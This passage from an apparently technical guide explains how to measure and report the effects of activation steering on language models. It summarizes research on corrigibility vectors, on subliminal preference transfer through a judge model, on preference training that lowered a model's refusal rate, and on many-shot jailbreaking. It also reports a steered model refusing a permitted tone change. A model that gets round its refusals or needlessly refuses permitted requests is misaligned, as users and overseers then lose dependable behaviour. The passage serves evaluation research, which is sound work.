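Different forms of one answer, such as capitalized and lowercase, can also move in different directions. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small "student" models to write lists of numbers or made-up syllables, with rewards from a judge model that had a built-in preference for one animal. In some conditions, the student's own preference moved toward that animal, although the lists never named it. One student's log-odds for "sloth" over "lemur", measured inside fixed sentences, moved twice as far as its log-odds for "warbler" over "slug". But only the warbler training shifted the capitalized singular, the form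 the student uses when it answers directly. In the sloth training, the lowercase form moved the opposite way. A pooled probability handles this better than the probability of a single form because it weights each form by how often the model would write it.

### A whole answer

If the answers are phrases or sentences without labels, the researcher can score the complete string. For an answer $a$ with $T$ tokens, the log-probability is a sum:

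$$\ln P(a \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

Here $a_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. The model conditions on these tokens even where it would have written something else.

The sum is the exact log-probability of the string, but it favors short answers. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give a string probability of 0.25, while twenty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give about 0.01. Dividing the sum by $T$ reverses this ranking because the long answer's tokens are more probable on average. Length matters less when a researcher compares the same answer before and after steering, since the sum and the average always move in the same direction, but it still affects the size of the change. If steering raises every token's log-probability by 0.1, the sum rises by 0.5 for a five-token answer and by 5 for a fifty-token answer. Averaging the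 sums over questions therefore gives long answers more weight. The per-token average avoids this, but it is no longer the log-probability of the string.

Yu and colleagues used the per-token average to test a steering vector they built to favor correct answers in Gemma-3-4B. The vector raised the correct answer's score more than the wrong answer's when the model already preferred the correct answer, but it favored the wrong answer when the model initially preferred that one. Both results held on tests of social bias and safety knowledge. The two effects could cancel out in an average over all the questions, so researchers should also score questions separately by the model's initial preference.

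The probability of an exact string doesn't include its paraphrases. If a model shifts from "Yes, I consent" to "Yes, I agree", the first string becomes less probable even though the model's answer hasn't changed. To cover every wording, Yu and colleagues had to sample. They drew 64 solutions to each math problem and grouped them by final answer.

### A written reply in a chat

Pres and colleagues made the first direct case for scoring likelihoods in open-ended contexts. They argue that an evaluation of steering should test open-ended generation, which is how people will use the model, and account for the model's confidence in the tokens it samples. It should also allow comparisons between behaviors, which a list of wedding words does not allow, and comparisons with an informative baseline such as the unsteered model.

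They argue for using confidence by citing the car question, where "latter" and "immediate" tied at 0.39 while the sampled text showed only the patient answer. They argue for open-ended generation by citing an experiment on corrigibility. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat a system prompt that told it never to let users change it, added the corrigibility vector at strength 2, and asked whether it authorized a change to a more formal tone. The model authorized the change when the question came with two lettered options, but without them it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

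This is weak evidence, because the paper gives one sampled reply in each format, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. A second sample might have given the opposite result, by the paper's own argument about random seeds.

#### The pipeline and its results

Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts from Panickssery and colleagues and used GPT-4 to write two continuations for each, one that matches the behavior and one that opposes it. They made these datasets for truthfulness, corrigibility and myopia. They then computed the log-likelihood of every continuation under the steered and unsteered models, with the prompt in chat format. The formula is the same as for a whole answer, applied to a longer text.

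They then rescaled each model's likelihoods by the midpoint between its most likely opposing continuation and its least likely matching one. Their final score is the average change on the matching continuations that were least likely under the unsteered model and the opposing ones that were most likely. Using only these hardest cases keeps those where the model already behaves as desired from diluting the result.

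The table gives the changes for the hardest 25, 50 and 75 percent of continuations. In both columns, a positive number is a change in the desired direction.

| Intervention | Rise in matching continuations | Fall in opposing continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (ITI) | 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 |
| Reversed hallucination vector (CAA) | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.07, 0.06 |
| Corrigibility (CAA) | −0.01, −0.001, −0.01 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.003 |
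| Myopia (CAA) | −0.02, −0.03, −0.03 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Hallucination (CAA) | 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Sycophancy (CAA) | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.003 |

Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the outputs of selected attention heads in a direction associated with truthfulness. It made truthful continuations more likely and false ones less likely by similar amounts. The reversed hallucination vector mainly made false continuations less likely. The myopia vector made both matching and opposing continuations less likely. Panickssery and colleagues had suggested that the sycophancy vector might reduce truthfulness, so Pres and colleagues tested it on truthful and false continuations and found almost no effect. They conclude that CAA works less well than earlier papers had reported.

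The two columns are the most useful part of this method. A single difference between matching and opposing continuations would have given the myopia vector a score of +0.03 on the hardest quarter, even though the vector made short-sighted replies less likely. The columns also separate promotion from suppression, which matters for goals such as reducing toxic text.

The numbers are less reliable. All the experiments used versions of one model, and the hardest quarter of 50 prompts is about 12 continuations. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so differences of 0.01 may be noise. It also rescales each model's results using that model's own reference point, so a drop shared by all the continuations can partly or wholly disappear from the comparison.

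Pres and colleagues acknowledge that text written by GPT-4 might be unusual for Llama. They consider this less serious because they compare the same text before and after steering. That comparison cancels out any constant penalty Llama gives GPT-4's style, but steering can also change Llama's own wording. A vector could make Llama accept corrections more often in its own words while making GPT-4's version of the same reply less likely. Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not account for the whole next-token distribution.

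### Renormalizing over the offered answers

Researchers who compare two answers often divide by their total probability:

$$P(A \mid \{A, B\}) = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Dividing A's probability by the answer mass, which is the total probability on the offered answers, gives A's share. Renormalizing this way makes little difference if the answer mass stays close to 1, but if steering changes the answer mass, the share can be badly misleading, as in this invented example.

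| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Probability of B | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Probability of everything else | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| A's renormalized share | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The share of A more than doubles, while its probability falls from 30 percent to 4 percent. The vector reduces the probability of both answers, but B's falls by a larger factor. A researcher who reports only the share would report a strong effect in favor of A, although the model now gives that answer much less often.

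The low answer mass shows only that the two labels no longer account for most of what the model writes, not that the steering failed. The remaining 95 percent could be nonsense or refusals, or sentences such as "I would go with the first option", which mean the same as A. To find out, the researcher has to look at the most likely other tokens or sample some outputs.

Bianco and Shiller found that the two readings disagreed. They steered along the difference between the model's average activations for pleasure and pain prompts, at strengths from −200 to +200. When they applied the vector to one attention head in layer 14, steering strength had a correlation of 0.88 with the renormalized share of "2" against "3", but −0.23 with the full probability of the token "2". When they applied it to the residual stream after layer 15, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.20.

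They prefer the renormalized share because it isolates the choice between 2 and 3. It does, but it leaves out 1, the third answer the prompt offered, and everything that was not a digit. The paper does not report how much probability went to these other outputs. The correlation of −0.23 comes from 38 points and could be chance, so it does not establish that "2" became less likely. A correlation near zero also does not show that the probability of "2" stayed the same. If strong steering in both directions drew probability away from the digits, the losses on the two sides would cancel in the correlation. Reporting the answer mass at each strength would have shown whether this happened.

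### Separate log-odds for preference and utility

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the share with two numbers. Preference measures how strongly the model leans toward one side of a concept, such as a positive restaurant review over a negative one. Utility measures its ability to produce a coherent and relevant answer, whichever side it takes.

They start from a pair of answers, $a^+$ for the concept and $a^-$ against it. They assume that preference and utility are independent, so that each answer's probability is a product:

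$$P(a^+ \mid x) = U q, \qquad P(a^- \mid x) = U(1 - q)$$

Here $U$ is the probability of a valid answer, the same for both sides, and $q$ is the probability of preferring the positive side. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels $U$ and gives the preference log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{q}{1-q} = \ln \frac{P(a^+ \mid x)}{P(a^- \mid x)}$$

Adding the equations cancels $q$, so $U = P(a^+ \mid x) + P(a^- \mid x)$. The utility log-odds are then

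$$\ln \frac{U}{1-U} = \ln \frac{P(a^+ \mid x) + P(a^- \mid x)}{1 - P(a^+ \mid x) - P(a^- \mid x)}$$

In the invented example, with A as the positive answer, the preference log-odds rise from −0.69 to 1.39 and the utility log-odds fall from 2.20 to −2.94. Together, these changes mean that A has become more likely relative to B, but the combined probability of A and B has fallen sharply.

#### What the independence assumption does

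Any two probabilities can be written as such a product, because $U$ is their sum and $q$ is the renormalized share. Data from one pair therefore cannot contradict the assumption. The assumption adds the interpretation that the two texts are equally good answers and differ only in the concept. If the positive review is clumsier than the negative one, the probability it loses for clumsiness will be counted as a preference against the concept.

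The name "utility" is also too broad for what the formula measures. $U$ is the answer mass of two particular strings. For a choice between A and B, it is close to the probability of a valid answer. For restaurant reviews, the model could write many other good reviews, and the formula counts them all as failures. A fall in $U$ then means that the model is less likely to produce one of the two given reviews, not necessarily that its writing has become worse.

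Xu and colleagues compute a string's log-probability by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, but they allow the per-token average when the two answers differ in length. With averages, the utility formula can be undefined. If the two answers' average token probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, their sum is 1.3, and the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. The preference formula still works as a comparison of averages, but the utility formula needs the full sums.

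#### Utility falls as steering gets stronger

Xu and colleagues measured both quantities in two chat models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They used questions about psychopathy and power-seeking, along with ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They compared steering vectors with two kinds of fine-tuning whose effects they could scale in the same way.

In all of these, the utility log-odds were generally highest near a steering strength of zero, though slight steering increased them in some cases. They fell as the strength grew in either direction and eventually leveled off. The preference log-odds responded in three stages.

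They explain the fall geometrically. Training leaves the model's activations in a limited region that the later layers can process reliably, and a strong push moves them out of it. They express this as

$$\ln \frac{U}{1-U} = \beta D(m) + b, \qquad D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $m$ is the steering strength, $m_0$ is the strength at which $D$ peaks, and $L$ and $p$ control how fast it declines. The values of $m_0$, $L$ and $p$ differ between positive and negative strengths. The curves fit well, typically explaining more than 97 percent of the variation in utility. However, a formula with about eight adjustable numbers could fit many smooth declines, so the fit is weak evidence for the geometric explanation. The decline itself doesn't depend on the explanation, and it makes renormalized shares least trustworthy at the high strengths where they often look most impressive.

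### When training lowers both answers

Preference training has the same problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). The loss depends on the model only through the ratio $P(y^+ \mid x) / P(y^- \mid x)$. Suppose both replies start at a probability of 0.20, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.01. The ratio rises from 1 to 10 and the loss falls, although the preferred reply is now half as likely and other replies have gained 29 percentage points of probability.

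Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that the lost probability can go to replies with the opposite meaning. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, its refusal rate fell from 74 to 33 percent. They trace the effect to training pairs in which the preferred and rejected replies have similar internal representations.

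Steering can therefore improve the ratio between two answers while increasing the behavior that the developer wanted to prevent. Developers can use the total probability of the two answers as a warning sign, but they can only tell whether the change is harmful by examining the other outputs.

Xu and colleagues built a safeguard into the loss they use to train steering vectors and fine-tune models. The loss rewards a wider gap between the two answers' log-probabilities only up to a set margin, and it penalizes low probability on either answer. With a steering vector on Gemma-2-9B-IT, the method reached 99 percent accuracy on the psychopathy questions. A language model rated the steered model's free text on power-seeking at 3.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.87 without steering.

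A vector trained with a DPO-based method reached the same 99 percent accuracy, but its power-seeking rating was only 1.93. Likelihood displacement could produce this pattern, but the results don't prove that it did, because the accuracy and the ratings come from different tasks and the paper doesn't report how the absolute probabilities changed.

### The order of the answers

Forced-choice readings can also be skewed because a model may favor the first answer or the letter A, regardless of content. The usual remedy is to ask each question with the answers in several orders and average the results. The meaning of that average depends on the scale used.

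Yu and colleagues model the logit of an answer's label as the sum of the logarithm of the answer's underlying probability, a constant for the order in which the answers are listed, and an effect of the answer's position. For two answers, let $d$ be the underlying log-odds of the first answer over the second and $B$ the advantage of the first position. The measured log-odds are $d + B$ in one order and $d - B$ in the other, so their average is $d$. With more answers, the position effects still cancel if every answer appears in every position equally often. For four answers, four rotations of the list are enough.

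Averaging probabilities gives a different result:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(d + B) + \sigma(d - B)\right], \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Yu and colleagues prove that this average preserves the ranking of the two answers but not, in general, the underlying probability. For example, if the underlying probability is 0.80 (so $d = 1.39$) and $B = 2$, the two orders give 0.97 and 0.35, which average to 0.66. The ranking is enough for Dierking and colleagues' count, because they averaged the probabilities and then recorded only which answer was ahead.

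The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds matters more when measuring a shift, because steering can change the position bias itself. If a vector raises $B$ from 0 to 3 and leaves the underlying preference at 0.80, the average probability falls from 0.80 to 0.58, while the average log-odds stay the same. The average probability is the rate at which the model would choose the answer if users saw the two orders equally often. The average log-odds measure the model's preference apart from position, so a researcher who wants to know whether the vector changed that preference needs the log-odds.

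The cancellation is exact only if position affects all answers equally. Yu and colleagues show that if the leftover effect on each answer, averaged over the orders, is at most $\varepsilon$, the error in the log-odds is at most $2\varepsilon$. They don't estimate $\varepsilon$ for real models.

#### A rule for falling back on samples

Kim and Choi faced order effects larger than the change they wanted to measure. They compared pairs of students trained under judges with different favorite animals, using 40 forced-choice questions in both orders. The sign of the difference between the two students often reversed with the order. In the model above, the shift is $\Delta d + \Delta B$ in one order and $\Delta d - \Delta B$ in the other, so its sign reverses whenever the change in position bias exceeds the change in preference. A typical preference shift in this study changed the ratio between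 the two names' probabilities by only about 7 percent, so even a slight change in position bias could hide it.

Kim and Choi therefore used ten open questions instead of forced choice for individual pairs of students. They measured the probability of each animal's name as the first word of the answer, pooled over its spellings. They trusted this measurement only if the average of the two names' log-probabilities had fallen by no more than 0.45 during training, which is a fall of about 36 percent in the geometric mean of the two probabilities. Otherwise, their rule was to judge behavior from sampled answers. Of the 46 experimental conditions, 25 failed the test.

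They attribute the failures to the judge's scores. The judge ran on the same base model as the student, so it gave high scores to text the student was already likely to produce. Training on those scores made typical outputs more likely and rare ones, such as answers that open with an animal's name, less likely. Both names therefore lost probability, regardless of which animal the judge preferred.

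A fixed limit of this kind is a good safeguard, but for strong steering it should apply to the answer mass instead of the average log-probability. Suppose a vector moves A from 0.50 to 0.99 and B from 0.50 to 0.01. The steering has worked and the answer mass is still 1, but the average log-probability has fallen by 1.6 because B's logarithm drops so far. Under a limit on that average, the researcher would reject a sound reading. In the earlier example, where A ended at 0.04 and B at 0.01, the researcher would sample under either version of the rule.

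## Choosing the scale on which to measure the shift

Researchers usually express the change in a probability with and without steering as a difference in the probability itself, its natural logarithm, or its log-odds, $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$. The same change can look large on one scale and negligible on another. The table shows how a log-odds shift of +2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4, changes four starting probabilities.

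| Before | After | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | +0.006 | +1.99 | +2 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | +0.06 | +1.94 | +2 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.38 | +0.57 | +2 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.04 | +0.04 | +2 |

For small shifts, the change in probability is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the change in log-odds. That factor is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.01 or 0.99. A vector that changes the log-odds equally on every prompt therefore looks far more effective on prompts where the probability started near 0.5.

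Probability is the better scale for estimating how much steering changes the frequency of a behavior. A rise of 0.06 means about six more outputs in every hundred will show the behavior, provided that the measured probability covers the behavior and users sample at temperature 1. To measure how strongly the vector pushes the model, log-odds work better, because the same push changes them by the same amount whatever the starting probability.

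Log probability works well for behaviors whose probability stays far below 50 percent, where it changes by almost the same amount as the log-odds. It works poorly for probabilities near 1. If steering raises a refusal probability from 0.99 to 0.999, the log probability rises by only 0.009, although failures to refuse have become ten times rarer. The logarithm of the failure probability falls by 2.3, so it is the better choice in this range.

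### Why steering acts on log-odds

The case for log-odds comes from how a steering vector passes through the softmax. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes this in a simplified model, where each prompt has its own activation vector and a single matrix turns that vector into logits. The steering vector is again a difference of means, between prompts that express a concept and prompts that do not.

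Because the logits are linear in the activations, adding the vector at strength $\lambda$ adds $\lambda M_i$ to the logit of token $i$. If the model has learned its training probabilities perfectly, $M_i$ is the token's average log-probability after the concept prompts minus its average after the others. Constants that are the same for every token cancel in the softmax, which leaves

$$p_i(\lambda) = \frac{p_i\, e^{\lambda M_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\lambda M_j}}$$

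Steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to sum to 1. The denominator cancels when we divide one token's probability by another's, so the log-odds between tokens $i$ and $j$ change by $\lambda(M_i - M_j)$. This change is linear in the steering strength $\lambda$, with the same slope on every prompt.

The probabilities do not follow such a line. In this invented example, a vector for joy acts on "joyful" ($M = 2$), "happy" ($M = 1$) and all other tokens ($M = -1$).

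| Strength | happy | joyful | Both together | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls, because "joyful" gains faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability has a single peak like this, except for tokens with the highest or lowest $M$. A researcher who tracked only "happy" would conclude that the vector worked less well at strength 4 than at strength 2. The total probability for the concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, and its log-odds rise almost linearly, by between 2.2 and 2.8 with each step.

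Taimeskhanov and colleagues then tested eleven real language models on concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. The probabilities of most tokens they tracked rose and then fell, as predicted. They also sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each steering strength and had a language model judge whether the concept was present. The share of completions judged to contain the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength changed. Some of the exceptions arose because punctuation became the most likely token and the text degenerated. They note that a concept's token probabilities can change while remaining too low for its words to appear often in samples.

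The same analysis also shows that, for small steering strengths $\lambda$, the model's average log score on its training text worsens in proportion to $\lambda^2$. Doubling a small $\lambda$ therefore doubles the shift in log-odds between two tokens but roughly quadruples the damage to the model's predictions.

### Predicting the response curve

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use the straight line to predict how chat models respond to steering and to examples in the prompt. They describe the model's choice in Bayesian terms, as a weighing of one concept, such as a psychopathic persona, against its opposite. The model starts with some prior log-odds for the concept. Examples in the prompt add evidence, and steering shifts the prior by a constant amount per unit of strength:

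$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = a\lambda + b + \gamma N^{k}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the answer that matches the persona, $b$ is the prior log-odds without steering, $a$ is the change in log-odds per unit of steering strength, and $N$ is the number of examples. The exponent $k$ is below 1, so each further example adds less evidence than the one before.

They tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using contrastive activation addition and five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions. The sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would make a given statement, and "Yes" matches the persona for exactly half of the questions. Each prompt included between 0 and 128 examples of persona-matching answers.

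The predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 on steering strengths left out of the fitting. The correlation was also 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was 0.87 for traits the models already tended to show.

This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but the correlation of 0.98 is less impressive for three reasons. Cross-validation over strengths mostly tests interpolation between neighboring strengths, not prediction for new behaviors. The correlation would also stay high if every prediction were too large by the same factor. And Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, which they acknowledge it describes better than the raw data.

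The formula predicts that behavior can change suddenly even when the steering strength increases steadily. Suppose $b = -6$ and $a = 2$, and the prompt contains no examples. As the strength increases from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, the probability rises from 0.002 to 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. The first step adds less than 2 percentage points and the third adds 38, although each adds 2 to the log-odds.

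Examples can also carry a steered model across the threshold. At strength 1 in this case, the log-odds are −4 and the behavior looks rare. If a long prompt adds 5 units of evidence, the probability rises to 0.73. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the matching answer becomes the likelier one:

$$N^* = \left( -\frac{a\lambda + b}{\gamma} \right)^{1/k}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured crossover points was 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues connect this to many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a prompt with examples of harmful answers until the model copies them. A vector that looks harmless on short prompts may therefore need testing on long ones, and its effect shows up in the log-odds before it shows up in the probability.

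### Where the straight line ends

The linear relationship holds only for moderate steering strengths. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues found the expected curve between −3 and +3 for the three harmful personas, but only between −1.5 and +1.5 for the two nihilism sets. With much stronger steering, the average probability of the matching answer returned to 0.5, even after 128 examples. Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, at any strength.

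Xu and colleagues, who separate preference from utility, describe three stages in the preference log-odds. They change linearly for weak steering, bend in a transitional stage, and then flatten in a convergence stage. The curve they fit is

$$(a\lambda + c)\, D(\lambda) + b$$

where $D$ has the same form as the decay factor in their utility formula. It stays near 1 for weak steering, which leaves a straight line with slope $a$. As the strength grows, $D$ shrinks and cancels part or all of the further push. In most of their settings this curve explains more than 95 percent of the variation in preference.

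Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that standard transformers must have such a limit. These models rescale their activations to a fixed size before computing logits. A large enough steering vector dominates the activation, and rescaling removes the effect of its length. The logits then settle at values that depend on the vector's direction, regardless of the prompt.

That limit would also explain the return to 0.5. A model that ignores the prompt gives "Yes" the same probability on every question. Since "Yes" is the matching answer for half the questions and "No" for the other half, the average is 0.5 whether the model always answers "Yes", always answers "No", or picks at random, as long as it gives one of the two answers. An average of 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that the model gives "Yes" and "No" similar probabilities on individual questions.

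Before summarizing a vector by its slope, a researcher should plot the log-odds against the steering strength and fit the slope only over the range where the points lie on a line. A slope fitted over a wider range combines the vector's effect on the behavior with the breakdown of the model.

### Slopes, and inputs that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) made the slope a standard summary. Tan, Chanin and colleagues replaced the probability of the matching letter with the logit difference between the matching answer and the other, because they expected it to respond more linearly to changes in the activations. On any single question, the logit difference ranks steering strengths in the same order as the renormalized probability.

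They measured the average logit difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to +1.5, in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. Its slope is the vector's steerability. For these seven strengths, the least-squares formula reduces to

$$S = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{k=1}^{7} \lambda_k\, \bar{m}(\lambda_k)$$

where $\bar{m}(\lambda_k)$ is the mean logit difference at strength $\lambda_k$. A steerability of 1 means that each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 2.7, in the geometric average over questions. The units are those of the vector itself, so a longer vector in the same direction gets a higher score. A vector that raises the logit difference equally in both directions gets a score of zero.

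Tan and colleagues applied this to 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and also computed the slope for each question separately. Within every dataset the slopes varied widely, and some were negative, which means that steering had the opposite of its intended effect. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Some distributions had two clusters, one of positive slopes and one of negative slopes. The dataset's slope doesn't show this variation because it is the mean of the questions' slopes. A mean of 0.5 can come from a slope of 0.5 on every question, or from 2 on half of them and −1 on the rest.

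The answer labels explained part of the variation. The vector moved the model more easily when the matching answer was B in one corrigibility dataset, and when it was A in a self-awareness dataset. Models were also generally easier to steer toward "Yes" than toward "No". These patterns appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. Subtracting the unsteered reading removes an ordinary preference for one letter, but it doesn't remove this bias, which affects the change itself. For lettered questions, averaging the log-odds shifts over both answer orders would still remove part of it.

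Later work confirmed that reversals are common. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared vectors built from several types of prompt. All types raised the logit difference on average, but it fell on between 29 and 43 percent of the test questions, and on about half in the six least steerable datasets.

Braun reports three numbers for each of 36 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. The effect size is the change in logit difference at steering strength 1, the reliability measure is the share of questions for which that change is negative, and the steerability score is the slope defined by Tan and colleagues. Vectors were more reliable when they were averages of activation differences that pointed in similar directions.

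The share of questions that move the wrong way is the same on both scales, because the renormalized probability always moves in the same direction as the logit difference. But the share ignores the size of each change. A vector with almost no effect may move half of the questions slightly up and half slightly down, and a strong but inconsistent vector may give the same share with large changes in both directions. A report should therefore give the spread of the shifts alongside the share.

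### Why one strength is not enough

Measuring at a single steering strength can also mislead when a researcher compares two settings. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) examines what happens when developers tune a vector in ordinary chat and then use it in an agent, a model that works through a task with tools over several turns. The usual summary is a gain ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at the same strength.

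Pinto argues that this ratio mixes potency with efficacy. Potency concerns how much steering is needed to produce the effect, and efficacy concerns how much usable effect the steering can produce. Suppose the log-odds rise by 1 per unit of strength in both settings and cross zero at strength 4 in chat and strength 5 in the agent. The vector is then slightly less potent in the agent but has the same efficacy. The ratio of the agent's probability gain to chat's, with each gain measured from the unsteered probability, is 0.40 at strength 2 and 0.98 at strength 8.

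In Pinto's experiments, with about 200 graded outputs per setting and strength, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others in all five cases suitable for scoring. For Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, and in one test on Qwen2.5-7B it ranged from 10.05 down to 0.84. Depending on the strength chosen, a researcher could have reported that the agent setting amplifies or weakens steering. At one strength for each model, the ratios were nearly equal (1.00 and 1.04), although Llama needed more steering in the agent setting than in chat and Qwen needed less.

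Pinto proposes comparing the midpoints of the two curves instead. For Llama-3.1-8B, the midpoint rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent, and for Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 33.0 to 20.6. Because strength units differ between models, the proportional change is easier to compare. The agent midpoint was 62 percent of the chat midpoint in both this Qwen test and the Gemma-3-12B test, although the raw shifts were −12.4 for Qwen and −886 for Gemma.

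Midpoints have limits too. In the linear formula from Bigelow and colleagues, the midpoint is $-b/a$ when the prompt contains no examples. It can move because of a change in either the starting log-odds, $b$, or the push per unit of strength, $a$, so a researcher should also report the unsteered reading and the slope. Fitting a midpoint also requires testing many strengths, and incoherent text can distort the fit. In one test on OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response collapsed at high strength, and the fitted curve gave a midpoint shift of +20.4, while locating the point where the measured response first passed one half gave −3.6. Pinto excluded that case.

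### Averaging across prompts

The choice of scale can even reverse the sign of an average. Suppose a vector has these effects on two prompts:

| | Before | After | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.001 | 0.10 | +0.099 | +4.71 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.300 | −1.79 |
| Mean | | | −0.10 | +1.46 |

The mean log-odds rise by about 1.5, while the mean probability falls by about 0.10. On the log-odds scale, the average push is toward the behavior, because the odds rise by a factor of 111 on the first prompt and fall by a factor of 6 on the second. But if users send the two prompts equally often, they will see the behavior in 35 percent of outputs instead of 45 percent.

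A developer who wants to reduce the behavior in use should go by the mean probability here, but also note that the behavior has become 100 times more likely on the first prompt. A researcher studying what the vector does inside the model learns more from the two log-odds shifts, since their opposite signs rule out the constant push that the simplified theory predicts.

It also matters whether probabilities are averaged before or after they are converted to log-odds. Averaging first gives a shift of −0.42 instead of +1.46. The difference can be large even when the log-odds of every prompt shift by the same amount. If half of the prompts start at log-odds of −4 and half at +4, adding 2 to each raises the mean probability only from 0.50 to 0.56. The log-odds of that mean rise by 0.23, about a ninth of the shift in each prompt. Tan and colleagues averaged logit differences, whereas Bigelow and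 colleagues fitted their formula to average probabilities, so their slopes are not directly comparable.

Mean log-odds also give a lot of weight to changes between very small probabilities. A prompt whose probability rises from one in a hundred million to one in a million adds 4.6 to the total, as much as a prompt whose probability rises from 0.09 to 0.91. The median shift is less sensitive to such cases.

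Comparing two vectors prompt by prompt avoids some of these problems. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, steered Gemma-9B with its own vectors and with vectors translated from the smaller Gemma-2B. At each steering strength, they computed the correlation and squared error between the two sets of steered logit differences, and they found close agreement on most tasks. However, two vectors that did nothing would also agree perfectly, because both would leave the model's original logit differences unchanged. Subtracting those original differences first would isolate the effect of steering.

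Besides the mean shift, a report on a steering vector should give the average probability before and after steering, the median log-odds shift with its quartiles, the share of prompts whose probability moved the wrong way, and the typical size of those reversals. A scatter plot of each prompt's probability before and after steering shows most of this at once, including whether the reversals cluster among prompts where the behavior was already likely. The report should also split results by answer label and show the response curve across several steering strengths. To estimate uncertainty, researchers can resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's steered and unsteered readings together, because variation between prompts is usually the main limit on how far the result generalizes.

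## Sampling outputs and grading them

To measure how often a steered model shows a behavior in the text it generates, a researcher has to sample many outputs and have a grader judge them. The sampled rate depends on the prompts, the decoding settings and the grader, so the researcher should fix all three before looking at any steered output.

### Collecting the outputs

The prompts should resemble those the model will receive in use, and they must leave room for steering to change the model's behavior. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) used 50 harmless requests, which the model would normally answer, to test whether steering could make it refuse. They used prompts it would normally refuse to test whether steering could remove refusals.

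Researchers should choose the steering strength on one set of prompts and report results on another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering models to bring up a given concept, ran ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths, picked the best strength on five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) picked one strength per method on the full set of evaluation prompts, and acknowledges that this may inflate its results somewhat.

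Decoding settings should match the intended use and stay the same with and without steering. Published settings vary. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, while Wang and colleagues drew three outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) used greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues noticed that the decoding strategy could raise or lower a method's score, and they chose not to penalize repeated tokens.

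Graders should not know which outputs come from the steered model. The simplest way to do this is to shuffle the outputs and show the grader one at a time, without the steering strength. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), the language model that checked for broken text received each passage on its own. If the grader compares a steered output with an unsteered one, their order should be random, as it was in *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026).

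### Broken, truncated and ungraded outputs

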